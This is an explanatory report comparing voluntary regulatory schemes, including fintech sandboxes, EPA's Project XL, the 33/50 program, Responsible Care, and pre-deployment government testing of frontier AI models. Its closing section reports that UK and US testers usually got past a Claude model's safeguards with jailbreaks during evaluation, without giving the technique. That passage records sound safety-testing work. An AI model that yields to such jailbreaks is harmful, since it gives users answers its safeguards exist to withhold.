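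In its first-year report, the FCA gave mostly procedural evidence on safety. All the tests had followed its standard safeguards, and one firm had used its exit plan successfully after too few customers signed up. Some tests did produce evidence that customers benefited. In one, users of a savings product saved significantly more than a comparable group without it. But this result covered only one product, chosen by a firm that hoped to sell it.

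To find out whether the sandbox made people safer, someone would have to follow its firms after they left and compare their customers' losses and complaints with those of customers at similar firms that did not use the sandbox. The test period is too short to show this, because a lender could go six months without a default and still have made loans that most borrowers could not repay in the third year.

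The FCA's sandbox therefore succeeded by some measures but remains unproven by the most important one. It attracted firms and became a permanent service, and the FCA learned about new products from it. The FCA later drew on the sandbox's early tests of digital currencies when it developed policy on them.

### An American scheme that few firms joined

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried something similar with much less success. It enforces federal consumer-finance law but does not license lenders or payment companies, so start-ups did not need its permission to begin trading. AI developers likewise need no license to release a model.

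In 2016 the CFPB adopted a policy under which its staff could write a "no-action letter" saying they had no present intention of recommending enforcement against a product. Upstart, an online lender that used unconventional data to assess borrowers, received the first letter in September 2017, and no other firm received one under that policy.

The CFPB loosened the terms in 2019 and added a Compliance Assistance Sandbox, which could protect a firm from liability under certain laws if it acted in good faith. It granted only a handful of approvals, including one to Payactiv, which lets workers draw their wages before payday. In June 2022 the CFPB terminated that approval after objecting to the company's statements, which wrongly suggested the bureau endorsed its product. Three months later it ended both policies, having concluded that they did not encourage the innovation consumers needed.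 It published new versions in January 2025.

Firms held back from applying for the CFPB's no-action letters because a letter gave no protection from state regulators or private lawsuits, and applying drew the agency's attention to a legal weakness it might never have noticed. A British start-up, however, had to approach its regulator anyway, so it could only gain from a friendlier reception.

Still, the comparison cannot prove that the legal gate explains the difference. Britain has one main conduct regulator for finance, whereas the United States has many federal and state agencies. The CFPB's leadership also changed its position on these schemes after the administration changed in 2021, while the FCA has supported its sandbox for a decade.

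### Sandboxes for AI products

Demand for the British sandbox has grown, and AI is now one of the main reasons firms apply. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the agency received 194 applications in 2025 to the sandbox and a related advice service, and 31% of these involved AI. About 95 of the applications were for the sandbox, roughly twice as many as in 2024. The FCA accepted 13% of them, compared with about a third in the first year. It often turns down products that were novel a few years ago but are now ordinary, such as budgeting apps, and directs those firms to the normal authorization process.

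The sandbox has admitted AI products including an app from Count Finance that gives fully automated investment advice. The test examined whether the algorithm was accurate and reliable, and whether the firm's internal controls worked while real customers used the app. Bourn AI tested a system that helps assess small businesses for loans against their unpaid invoices.

The FCA has also added schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data and AI tools for experiments before they are ready for the market. It received 132 applications in 2025 and accepted 17%. In AI Live Testing, FCA staff work with firms that are about to use an AI system with customers. The first participants, which the FCA named in December 2025, included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. These banks presumably wanted to know how the FCA would apply its existing rules to AI before they committed themselves.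 They were already authorized, so they cannot have joined to get authorization faster.

The British government plans to extend the sandbox model across the whole economy. Its guide for businesses, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes a program under the Regulating for Growth Bill that would share its lessons openly.

The EU's AI Act requires each member country to have at least one AI sandbox in operation, though firms can choose whether to join. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but few of the Act's supporting arrangements were ready in time. An amending law, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported on July 24, extended the deadline to August 2, 2027.

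Under the Act, a company may not sell a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, unless the system meets the Act's requirements. In these sandboxes, the company can get advice on meeting those requirements and a written report that helps it prove the system complies. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it also avoids fines under the Act for what happens during the test, although it remains liable for any harm to other people.

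But many of the AI Act's requirements do not yet apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the date the main rules for high-risk systems take effect, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery that other EU laws already regulate. Until those dates approach, firms have less reason to seek an authority's help, though some may seek it earlier because they are unsure how to comply. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to show companies how to meet the high-risk rules.

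There is also a risk that the EU's 27 governments will run rather different schemes. On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed non-binding common principles for sandboxes. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The amended AI Act also allows the Commission's AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole EU. Smaller companies would have priority there, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, and they are the kind of firm that gained most from the UK's sandbox.

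## Why was the EPA's Project XL so slow and costly?

Factories need permits to pollute, so the EPA, like Britain's financial regulator, could offer volunteers something valuable. But it launched Project XL without new legal powers and without deciding how to judge whether a plant had become cleaner, so its staff had to negotiate both issues with each company.

President Clinton and Vice President Gore announced Project XL ("eXcellence and Leadership") in March 1995, when a newly Republican Congress was pressing for cuts in environmental regulation. A company could replace some of the rules for its plant with its own plan if the plan would achieve better results than full compliance, the government could enforce it, and the surrounding community supported it.

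That May, the EPA set a target of 50 projects within two years and allowed about six months to negotiate each one. It kept its criteria vague to avoid discouraging bold ideas. According to Steinzor (1996), in *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL*, the EPA had tentatively accepted 13 proposals from industrial plants by the end of August 1996, and talks on the earliest had run for more than a year.

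### A program without a statute

EPA staff had a motto, "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL," because a company whose plan broke no rules could go ahead without the program. But Congress had given the EPA no general power to waive environmental statutes, just as it later gave the FDA no general power to exempt trusted software companies. The EPA could change its own regulations, but not the requirements of the Clean Air Act or the other laws behind them.

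At first the EPA proposed to promise not to take enforcement action over violations listed in an agreement, but the violations would still have been illegal. American environmental statutes let private citizens sue polluters, so a neighbor or a competitor could have taken a company to court for doing what the EPA had agreed to. The company might then have had to return to the old rules after paying for new equipment.

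The EPA therefore turned to permits, variances and rules written for a single site, like the one for the West Virginia chemical plant. These changed what the law required of the company. Lund, who managed the program and wrote favorably about it in *Project XL*, argued that opponents could still challenge the EPA's decision but that the company was protected. Steinzor was less confident, because a court might find that the EPA had gathered too little evidence to justify a rule.

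Single-site rules also added work. The EPA had to publish each one for public comment, and a state that ran a federal program on the EPA's behalf often had to write a matching rule. Louisiana needed a new state law before it could write one.

Industry wanted Congress to authorize Project XL, but the EPA initially thought this unnecessary. The agency also saw an advantage in being unable to alter the statutes, because this reassured people who feared that "flexibility" meant weaker protection. That was a reasonable political judgment in 1995, but without authorization from Congress, lawyers had to find a separate legal route for each project.

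### Intel gets its cap

Intel makes computer chips in Chandler, Arizona. Its products go out of date quickly, so waiting for a permit review each time it changed its manufacturing process could be expensive. In November 1996 it signed an agreement that replaced the limits on individual sources of air pollution with a cap on the whole site's emissions. As long as it stayed under the cap, Intel could change its processes without review, and the EPA approved a major expansion of the plant in advance. Lund reported that the deal eliminated 30 to 50 permit reviews a year and avoided production delays worth millions of dollars.

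According to the EPA's *Intel Corporation*, Intel promised, as its part of the agreement, to keep emissions from the site, including any factory it added later, below the level at which the Clean Air Act treats a plant as a "major" source of pollution. It also promised that emissions would not grow faster than production.

Intel did not promise that its total emissions would fall, but its cap was below an existing legal threshold, which gave outsiders a fixed point of comparison. The agreement therefore depended less on guessing what the plant would have emitted otherwise. This probably made the agreement easier to conclude than 3M's, although Intel also took about a year after its selection to reach a deal.

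### 3M and the disputed baseline

3M wanted a similar cap for its largest American factory, in Hutchinson, Minnesota, where it made adhesive and magnetic tape. The coating process released volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which help form smog. 3M had fitted pollution controls to eight production lines where the law did not require them. Between 1989 and 1995, the plant's VOC emissions fell from 18,453 tons a year to 2,307, while output rose by two-thirds.

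The company proposed a ten-year cap of 4,500 tons. Whether this counted as "superior environmental performance" depended on the baseline, the pollution level the EPA compared it with. Wiessner (2002), in *Regulatory Innovation*, gives figures for several possible baselines. Wiessner was a lawyer for the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which took part in the talks and favored the experiment.

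| Possible baseline | VOCs, tons per year | Effect of a 4,500-ton cap |
|---|---|---|
| What 3M's permit allowed in 1995 | About 33,000 | 86% lower |
| 1995 emissions if 3M had switched off its voluntary controls | 17,181 | 74% lower |
| 3M's forecast for 2006, at full production with standard controls | 5,339 | 16% lower |
| The state agency's forecast for 2006, with stricter controls | 3,280 | 37% higher |
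| What the plant actually emitted in 1995 | 2,307 | 95% higher |

3M argued that it should get credit for the reductions it had made voluntarily. Its supporters added that the cap would put older production lines, which the Clean Air Act had exempted, under an enforceable limit for the first time. The state would review the cap three times and could lower it but not raise it.

National environmental groups objected that a plant could not be performing better if it was allowed to pollute almost twice as much. They had fought over this in the 1980s, when the EPA proposed an emissions trade at a Sohio fuel terminal in Ohio that it said would reduce pollution overall. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) showed that actual emissions would rise, and the EPA later withdrew the proposal.

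Both baselines have a serious flaw. If the EPA uses actual emissions, a company that cleaned up early has fewer cuts left to offer than one that waited. If it uses permitted emissions, it may grant new freedoms in return for emission levels the plant has already reached. Ideally, the EPA would compare against what the plant would have emitted without the agreement, but nobody can observe that, and at Hutchinson it was unusually hard to predict. 3M was spinning off its magnetic tape business and did not know exactly what the plant would make next. The tape lines captured about 99% of their solvent, but 3M assumed that controls on adhesive lines would capture only 90%. An adhesive line that used 1,000 tons of solvent would therefore release 100 tons, compared with about 10 tons from a tape line.

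The EPA and 3M nearly agreed on a "comparative actions test" that gave 3M some credit for its past controls and allowed for some expansion. Lund conceded that the test was extremely complex and would have been difficult to explain to the public. 3M would not accept it as an enforceable condition, because the plant might fail the test while emitting far less than the ordinary rules allowed. The company needed a permit to get its products to market, and it withdrew after more than a year of talks.

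Wiessner blamed the failure mainly on the EPA's lack of clear answers, which clashed with positions 3M had settled on before it applied. An earlier permit suggests that a cap was feasible when the baseline was not in dispute. In 1993 Minnesota capped VOCs at 3M's tape factory in St. Paul at 4,600 tons a year, about half of what the plant had emitted in 1991. The state took almost nine months to issue the permit and did not have to waive any federal rule.

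The EPA clarified its policy in April 1997. It would count voluntary controls in the baseline, so companies got no automatic credit for them, but it might consider those controls case by case when judging a project's other merits. It also expected larger environmental gains from companies that wanted more freedom. This clarification came too late for Hutchinson, and 3M's withdrawal had already discouraged other Minnesota companies, only two of which went on with proposals.

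### What each deal cost

In the fall of 1998, researchers at the think tank Resources for the Future telephoned representatives of the companies and EPA regional offices involved in 11 projects. Their paper, *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (Blackman and Mazurek, 1999), found that negotiating an agreement was expensive and that most of the cost came from companies' dealings with the EPA.

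*The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*, an EPA-funded final report by Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues, puts the average cost of a project at $460,000, including $350,000 for the company and $110,000 for the EPA's regional office. At that rate, 50 agreements would have cost $23 million. The true figure was higher because the estimate leaves out the EPA's headquarters, where some of the longest delays occurred.

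About half of the cost came from dealing with the EPA's regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Negotiations with local residents and environmental groups, which many people had expected to be the main expense, accounted for only about a fifth. When the researchers asked which issues had been most costly, companies and EPA staff most often chose the unclear meaning of "superior environmental performance" and poor coordination among EPA offices.

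The researchers also compared 23 characteristics of the projects and companies to see why some deals cost more than others. The complexity of the proposal mattered most. Every high-cost project either covered more than one plant or sought a cap like the ones Intel and 3M wanted, which would let a plant change production without new air permits. None of the low-cost projects sought such a cap. Eleven projects are too few to measure this effect precisely, and the costs were the participants' own estimates. Still, the pattern is worrying because the program was meant to attract ambitious ideas but made them the most expensive to pursue.

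High costs also favored large companies, which could expect large savings in return and made up nearly all of the sample. The paper company Weyerhaeuser, for example, expected to avoid $10 million in capital spending at its mill in Oglethorpe, Georgia. A small manufacturer that stood to save $50,000 a year would have needed seven years to recover the average cost of negotiating.

Krupnick and colleagues showed in a theoretical model that these costs could also harm the environment. A company that spends more on negotiating needs more relief to make joining worthwhile, which leaves the regulator less room to insist on cleaner results. Sharing successful ideas can also discourage companies from going first if competitors can get the same terms without paying for the negotiation.

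Andersen, a window manufacturer in Minnesota, sought relief from only two federal rules, but Wiessner expected it to wait more than four years in total for its permit. At least five parts of the EPA had to consider each project. Companies were also partly responsible for the delays, because they hesitated to give full information to agencies that might penalize them for it. Delay was itself costly. U.S. Filter, which recycled hazardous waste, had to drop half of its proposal after its main prospective customer bought its own treatment equipment instead of waiting for approval.

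Involving the community cost relatively little, but it still caused trouble. The EPA left each company to organize its own group of local stakeholders, partly because a federal law on advisory committees would have applied to a group run by the EPA. 3M's group included retired employees, the mayor and a representative of the chamber of commerce, but no environmental organization. A separate group that advised the state had a broader membership. The negotiators shut both groups out of the last four months of talks.

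### What did the EPA learn?

The EPA hoped to build successful experiments into its general rules, so that other companies could benefit without negotiating their own deals. By early 2000, Lund could cite three rules that included ideas from Project XL.

- A 1998 rule for pulp and paper mills included new ways to comply that the EPA had worked out with Weyerhaeuser. One let mills remove pollutants from their process water instead of controlling the gases from particular vents.
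- A 1998 rule for drug factories approved some production changes in advance, an idea from an agreement with the drug company Merck.
- A 1999 amendment for magnetic tape factories let them leave some solvent tanks less tightly controlled if they captured more pollution from their coating lines. This came from 3M's failed proposal.

The EPA's *Innovations in Core Functions* described 25 innovations from Project XL in 1999. Three of them had become general rules by then, a modest but real achievement. Some of the others, such as a manual for EPA staff, could never have become rules, and some projects had barely begun.

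The EPA gave Project XL too much credit for the paper rule. The agency expected the whole rule to eliminate 59% of the mills' toxic air emissions, but Weyerhaeuser had contributed only some optional ways of meeting it.

The dates also suggest that the EPA learned more from negotiating than from the experiments. It issued the paper rule 15 months after signing Weyerhaeuser's agreement, when the mill still had years of work left, and the drug rule 20 months after signing Merck's. The 3M experiment never took place, but 3M's data still helped by showing that its uncontrolled storage tanks emitted about as much as its uncontrolled mixing equipment. The EPA might have obtained such information more cheaply by asking companies for it while drafting the rules.

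Evidence of cleaner air is harder to judge. The EPA's *Project XL 2000 Comprehensive Report* (2000) credited five projects with eliminating 31,775 tons of common air pollutants since 1997. The EPA calculated this by subtracting each plant's emissions from the baseline in its agreement. If a baseline was higher than what the plant would have emitted without the project, the total includes pollution that the project did not eliminate.

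### How the program ended

The EPA streamlined its procedures in 1999, and the number of signed agreements rose from 14 in that year's report to 48 by November 2000. One redevelopment project, in Atlanta, had taken eight months to go from informal discussions to an initial agreement. Politics also hurried some signings. Wiessner described intense pressure on EPA staff to finish the U.S. Filter agreement before the presidential election, in which Gore was a candidate. To save time, the EPA sought consent from only some members of the stakeholder group.

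In 1995 the EPA accepted a proposal from Minnesota's pollution agency to run Project XL within the state. The two agencies never agreed on who would decide whether a project's results were good enough, and the state withdrew after almost five years.

Intel renewed its agreement in November 2001, according to the EPA's *Final Project Agreement*. The EPA has since closed Project XL and archived it under "Historical Information". Members of Congress had introduced bills in 1997 and 1999 to give similar experiments a firm legal basis, but neither became law.

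## Which firms volunteer, and does volunteering change what they do?

The cost of negotiating kept small manufacturers out of Project XL. Firms deciding whether to volunteer also consider what they would gain, what the regulator might discover, and what could happen if they refused. These considerations determine which firms join a pilot, and so how much the regulator can learn from it about the rest of the industry.

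### The decision as a formula

A firm does better by joining a voluntary scheme if

B + pM > C + qD

B is the benefit of joining, such as faster approval or a better reputation, and C is the cost of taking part. If the firm refuses, it faces a penalty or a mandatory rule with probability p and would then lose M. If it joins, the test finds a problem with probability q, and the firm would then lose D. For an AI developer, D might be the loss from a delayed launch.

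In a hypothetical example, joining a pilot brings a firm $2 million in benefits and costs it $1 million, a bad test result costs $10 million, and a mandatory rule would cost $20 million. If refusing has no consequences, the firm joins only if its chance of a bad result is below 10%, because the expected cost of that result must be less than the $1 million net benefit of joining. If refusing carries a 10% chance of the rule, joining also avoids an expected cost of $2 million, so the firm joins as long as its chance of a bad result is below 30%.

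The riskiest firms stay out unless the threat is large. With these numbers, a firm that is certain to fail the test joins only if p is above 0.45. Among ten hypothetical firms whose chances of failing run from 5% to 95% in ten-point steps, only the safest joins when there is no threat. When p is 0.1, the three safest join, and their average chance of failing is 15%, compared with 50% for all ten.

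A regulator can also attract riskier firms by raising B or lowering D. Halving D to 5, perhaps by giving firms time to fix problems before penalizing them, would double the two limits to 0.2 and 0.6. The financial pilots fit this pattern fairly well, since applying raised the expected loss, qD, only a little for a British start-up but more for an American lender.

The formula assumes that a firm can estimate q, that nobody will find the same problem if the firm stays out, and that joining involves a real test. Without one, q is close to zero for careful and careless firms alike, and the careless ones may gain the most from a respectable label. A scheme with a weak threat can therefore attract mostly safe firms or mostly risky ones, depending on how thorough its testing is.

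Refusing to volunteer can also become riskier as other firms join. In a model by González (2011), clean firms pay to certify how little they pollute so they can get a rebate on a pollution tax. The remaining firms are then dirtier on average, so the cleanest of them have a reason to certify too, and staying out increasingly suggests that a firm pollutes heavily. This works only if dirty firms cannot get the same certificate.

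### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Many voluntary agreements exist because firms expect something worse without them. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled a regulator that bargains with a polluter while a legislature might pass a law. They found that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off.

Suppose, for example, that a law would make a factory cut its pollution by 100 tons at a cost of $10 million, and that the law has a 40% chance of passing. Without an agreement, the factory's expected cost is $4 million and the expected cut is 40 tons. Factories usually make the cheapest cuts first, so a guaranteed cut of 40 tons should cost less than $4 million. Both sides can therefore gain from an agreement to cut 40 tons or slightly more. The factory may save more if it can choose its own methods.

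If the chance of a law rises to 80%, the factory will accept an agreement that costs up to $8 million. Segerson and Miceli found that a more likely law generally leads to larger pollution cuts, and that a sufficiently likely one can, but won't necessarily, lead to the ideal amount. But an agreement that benefits both sides exists even when the threat of a law is weak, and it may require very little, so a signature alone is poor evidence that a firm will change much.

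### Threatening an industry or a single firm

Laws usually apply to a whole industry, which gives each firm a reason to leave voluntary cuts to the others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't do this voluntarily, it will tax both $4 per unit emitted.

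The table gives the profits of Firm 1 and then Firm 2.

| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both join, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. But either could then drop out and earn $100, because the other would rather make the whole cut and earn $84 than pay the tax and earn $64. The stable result is that one firm joins and the other free-rides.

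Dawson and Segerson found that in a larger industry, some firms join and meet the target while others do nothing. The threat of a tax still gets the target met, but the cut costs more than necessary. In the example, it costs the two firms $16 in lost profit, compared with $8 if they had shared it equally. A stricter target is also less likely to be met voluntarily. If the regulator wanted a total of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn only $36, the same as under the tax needed to reach that target, so both firms might refuse.

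Free riding disappears if the regulator can tax only the firm that refuses. A firm that refused would then earn $64 whatever the other did, and a firm that joined would earn $96, so both would join. In the formula, p should measure how much a firm's own refusal raises the chance of punishment. One refusal among 500 chemical companies hardly affects whether Congress passes a law, but an inspector can visit the company that refused. Governments can also single out AI developers, as the US government did in 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model.

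### Did the 33/50 program reduce pollution?

The EPA's 33/50 program is a good test of these ideas because factories had to report their emissions whether they joined or not. The EPA began it in 1991 to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. A firm joined by sending a letter, set its own target, and could quit without penalty.

The EPA invited 10,167 firms to join a voluntary program to reduce pollution, and 1,294 joined (Innes and Sam, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, 2008). The firms that joined were 13% of those invited, but they had produced 59% of the releases in 1990. The program reached its goal of a 50% reduction a year early.

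Much of that success came from the choice of starting date. In *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, Mazurek reports that releases fell by 51% between 1988 and 1994, but by only about 28% when counted from 1991, the year the program began. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer.

Comparing participants with other firms removes some of these distortions. Between 1990 and 1996, releases fell by 59% among participants and 43% among non-participants. The program could have caused the 16-point gap, or participants might have cut more anyway.

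Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and corrected for self-selection. To do this, economists usually first estimate how likely each firm was to join, given its size, emissions and other known traits. They then use this estimate to adjust for hidden traits, such as an unusually committed manager, that could have led a firm both to join and to pollute less. Khanna and Damon still found a significant drop in releases between 1991 and 1993, which Innes and Sam put at less than 19%. Joining lowered firms' immediate return on investment but raised their expected long-term profits.

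Vidovic and Khanna (a different Khanna) disagreed in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007). They studied 19 groups of manufacturing industries and concluded that emissions were already falling for reasons unrelated to the program.

Innes and Sam also allowed for changes over time, in a sample of 319 manufacturers, and got the opposite result. They credited the program with cutting participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. However, 70% to 85% of this effect came in 1992, the first full year. That is quick for firms that had only just made their plans, so the estimate may include cuts already under way. Mazurek cites a survey in which 31% of participants had started reducing these chemicals before 1991. But the participants in Innes and Sam's sample were not simply claiming credit for earlier cuts, since they had reduced their releases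 by only 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for nonparticipants.

Later studies looked at individual factories. A company counted as a participant even if only one of its factories had made a commitment. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) studied 2,034 factories belonging to 197 participating companies, comparing those that had made their own commitments with those that had not. It found no difference attributable to the program. This design removes differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, but it would miss any improvement a company made at all its factories after joining.

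Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, also used commitments by individual factories and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect looked weaker when they counted participation by company, which may explain some of the earlier disagreement. Together, the studies make a modest effect plausible but don't establish its size.

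The evidence about why firms joined is better. In Innes and Sam's study, a company that had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990 was 12 percentage points more likely to join. The EPA had said that joining would not affect how it treated a firm. Yet by 1995 participants' factories had 26% to 37% fewer inspections than otherwise expected, depending on the model, and were 44% less likely to face enforcement.

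This fits the formula. The program involved no test, so q was low even for heavy polluters. Firms with bad records had the most to gain from better relations with inspectors. Inspectors could treat each firm differently, so no firm could benefit from goodwill a competitor had earned. Inspecting participants less often benefits the public only if they pollute less, which is disputed.

### Responsible Care and the value of a label

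A trade association, rather than a government, created the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most American chemical production, required its members to adopt a code of more than 100 management practices.

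The code required companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* found that it had never done so.

King and Lenox studied toxic releases from 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong to the voluntary program, presumably because the industry's bad reputation could hurt them most. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong. Because no outsider checked what members did, membership gave these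 firms some protection from criticism.

Members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The program may not have caused this, since firms that find it hard to cut pollution may have joined for help. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that removed fixed differences between firms and relied on those that joined or left during the period. Membership had no significant effect in this analysis, which could easily have missed a modest one because few firms changed their status.

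In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed the problem by studying companies that own several factories. Suppose local pressure forces the chemical company Dow to clean up a factory in New Jersey. Dow is then more likely to join the program, because meeting its standards is cheaper, but the pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow factory in Louisiana. If the Louisiana factory gets cleaner when conditions elsewhere push Dow into the program, the program is probably the cause. The economists found no such improvement on average, and some of their estimates showed members' factories polluting more. The method would fail if Dow transferred cleaner technology from one factory to the other, although the economists ran statistical checks for this.

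Responsible Care may have helped in a way that these comparisons don't measure. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and non-members improved faster after the program began than before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to firms outside it. An industry-wide threat would also push both members and non-members to improve, so comparing them would understate the threat's effect. But the industry might have improved without the program, and members improved no faster than they had before it.

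From 2005 the association required members to get certification from an outside auditor, as many critics had wanted. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical producers before and after the change, using data from 821 factories between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. A similar comparison of 1,136 factories by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

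Both results are disappointing for supporters of outside audits. One possible reason is that the original code covered how companies managed pollution, not how much they emitted. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan without showing that the plan works.

### Programs for the best performers

The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) have also run programs that were supposed to admit only exemplary sites. In principle, self-selection is useful here, because it can help an agency identify the safest sites and spend its inspectors' time on the others.

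The EPA's National Environmental Performance Track promised members public recognition, fewer inspections and looser regulation. In March 2009, Shiffman reported in *Obama expected to kill key Bush EPA program* that the new administration intended to close the program, which it soon did.

Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, concluded that nobody could show that members of the EPA's Performance Track program were top environmental performers. After analyzing participation in this and other EPA programs, they found that members stood out mainly for their outreach to government and community groups. Such outreach is a poor guide to which factories need fewer inspections, and a clean factory whose managers disliked publicity would probably never have applied.

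Since 1982, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have recognized sites with exemplary safety systems. By 2009 they covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers, according to the trade outlet EHS Today. In its 2009 report *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized OSHA's supervision of members.

GAO's auditors examined the program's files on 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. They found no record of follow-up by program staff, such as a review of whether the site should remain a member. Inspectors had found safety violations connected with some of the deaths, including seven serious violations at one site. GAO concluded that some sites therefore stayed in the program although they no longer met its definition of exemplary.

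OSHA failed to reliably reconsider a site's membership after a death there. It is less clear whether the 30 sites with deaths, out of more than 2,200, mean that members were more dangerous than similar workplaces. Judging that would require comparing death rates within the same industries and checking whether safer workplaces had been more likely to join. OSHA was poorly placed to do this because, as EHS Today reported, it had not developed proper goals or measures for the program.

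### Which conditions go with real change?

A credible threat has the clearest effect on how many firms enroll. Resources (2007), the magazine of Resources for the Future, summarized case studies of voluntary environmental programs in the United States, Europe and Japan. Stronger incentives attracted many more firms but made only a small difference to how much each one improved. Britain, for example, made agreements on energy and carbon emissions alongside a new energy tax. The agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all those eligible, but apparently led firms to do only a little more than they would have done anyway.

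Denmark used a stronger threat. It gave energy-intensive firms a rebate of almost all of a carbon tax if they signed an agreement, and they had to repay it if they failed to carry the agreement out. Firms also had to complete a verified energy audit and adopt every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough. Studies found reductions of 2% to 8%, though the higher figure came from a small sample. Free riding was impossible because the threat applied to each firm separately, but the reductions were still modest.

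Weak goals may be part of the explanation. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies, published between 1999 and 2007, of voluntary programs and found disappointing results, the trade outlet Environmental Protection reported in *Study* (2008). They noted that some companies took credit for joining a program without really following it. Darnall argued that specific and challenging goals lead to better performance.

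The case for outside verification is weaker than its supporters suggest. King argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on an outside threat and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. But the later studies of Responsible Care suggest that certification achieves little by itself. It is more likely to matter if the auditor measures the result the public cares about and a bad finding has consequences.

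Expulsion is one such consequence, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Responsible Care expelled no members and OSHA kept some unfit sites in its program, so both programs lacked a discipline that might have helped. Expulsion also works only if membership is valuable, because a firm that gets little from a program loses little by leaving it.

The most promising combination comes from nuclear power, where expert industry inspectors could find a problem at a particular plant and a regulator could act on it. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants, and King and Lenox cite researchers who consider it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice shared its findings with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

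Even this success is hard to prove. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that programs in concentrated industries usually enroll almost every firm at about the same time, leaving no similar firms outside the program to compare them with. Frontier AI has the same problem because only a few companies build the most capable models.

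## How does voluntary government testing of frontier models work now?

Because so few companies build frontier models, governments have been able to arrange testing by negotiating with each of them. The United States now has two arrangements. A small unit of the Commerce Department tests models under agreements it began signing with developers in 2024. Executive Order 14409 added a classified process in 2026, led by the National Security Agency (NSA). Britain has a single testing body, UK AISI, which relies heavily on American companies for access to the most capable models.

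### From pledges to agreements

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would develop their models safely and openly. These promises were general and did not give government scientists access to any particular model.

Both governments soon set up testing bodies. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute after hosting the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023. The United States placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement methods and technical standards. Because NIST is not a regulator, companies could show it their models without giving evidence to an agency that might penalize them. Fear of penalties had made companies in Project XL reluctant to share information with the EPA.

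The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements on August 29, 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set the terms for the institute's access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

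That fall the two institutes tested a model together for the first time, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the company released on October 22. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the teams had the model for a limited time, ran separate tests and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. They examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards.

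The cyber tests did not show clearly whether the new model was more dangerous than older ones. It solved 13 of the American team's 40 public challenges, while the best older model solved 14. The British team used 47 challenges, most of them private, and the new model led by 36% to 29% on those at "apprentice" level. The institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error.

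The biology tests were more informative. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model usually scored well below human experts. When the American team gave it specialized biology software, it sometimes beat the experts, so a test of the model alone would have understated what a user could do with it. Both teams could also usually get past the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and Anthropic was free to decide what to do about that.

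### New names and more companies

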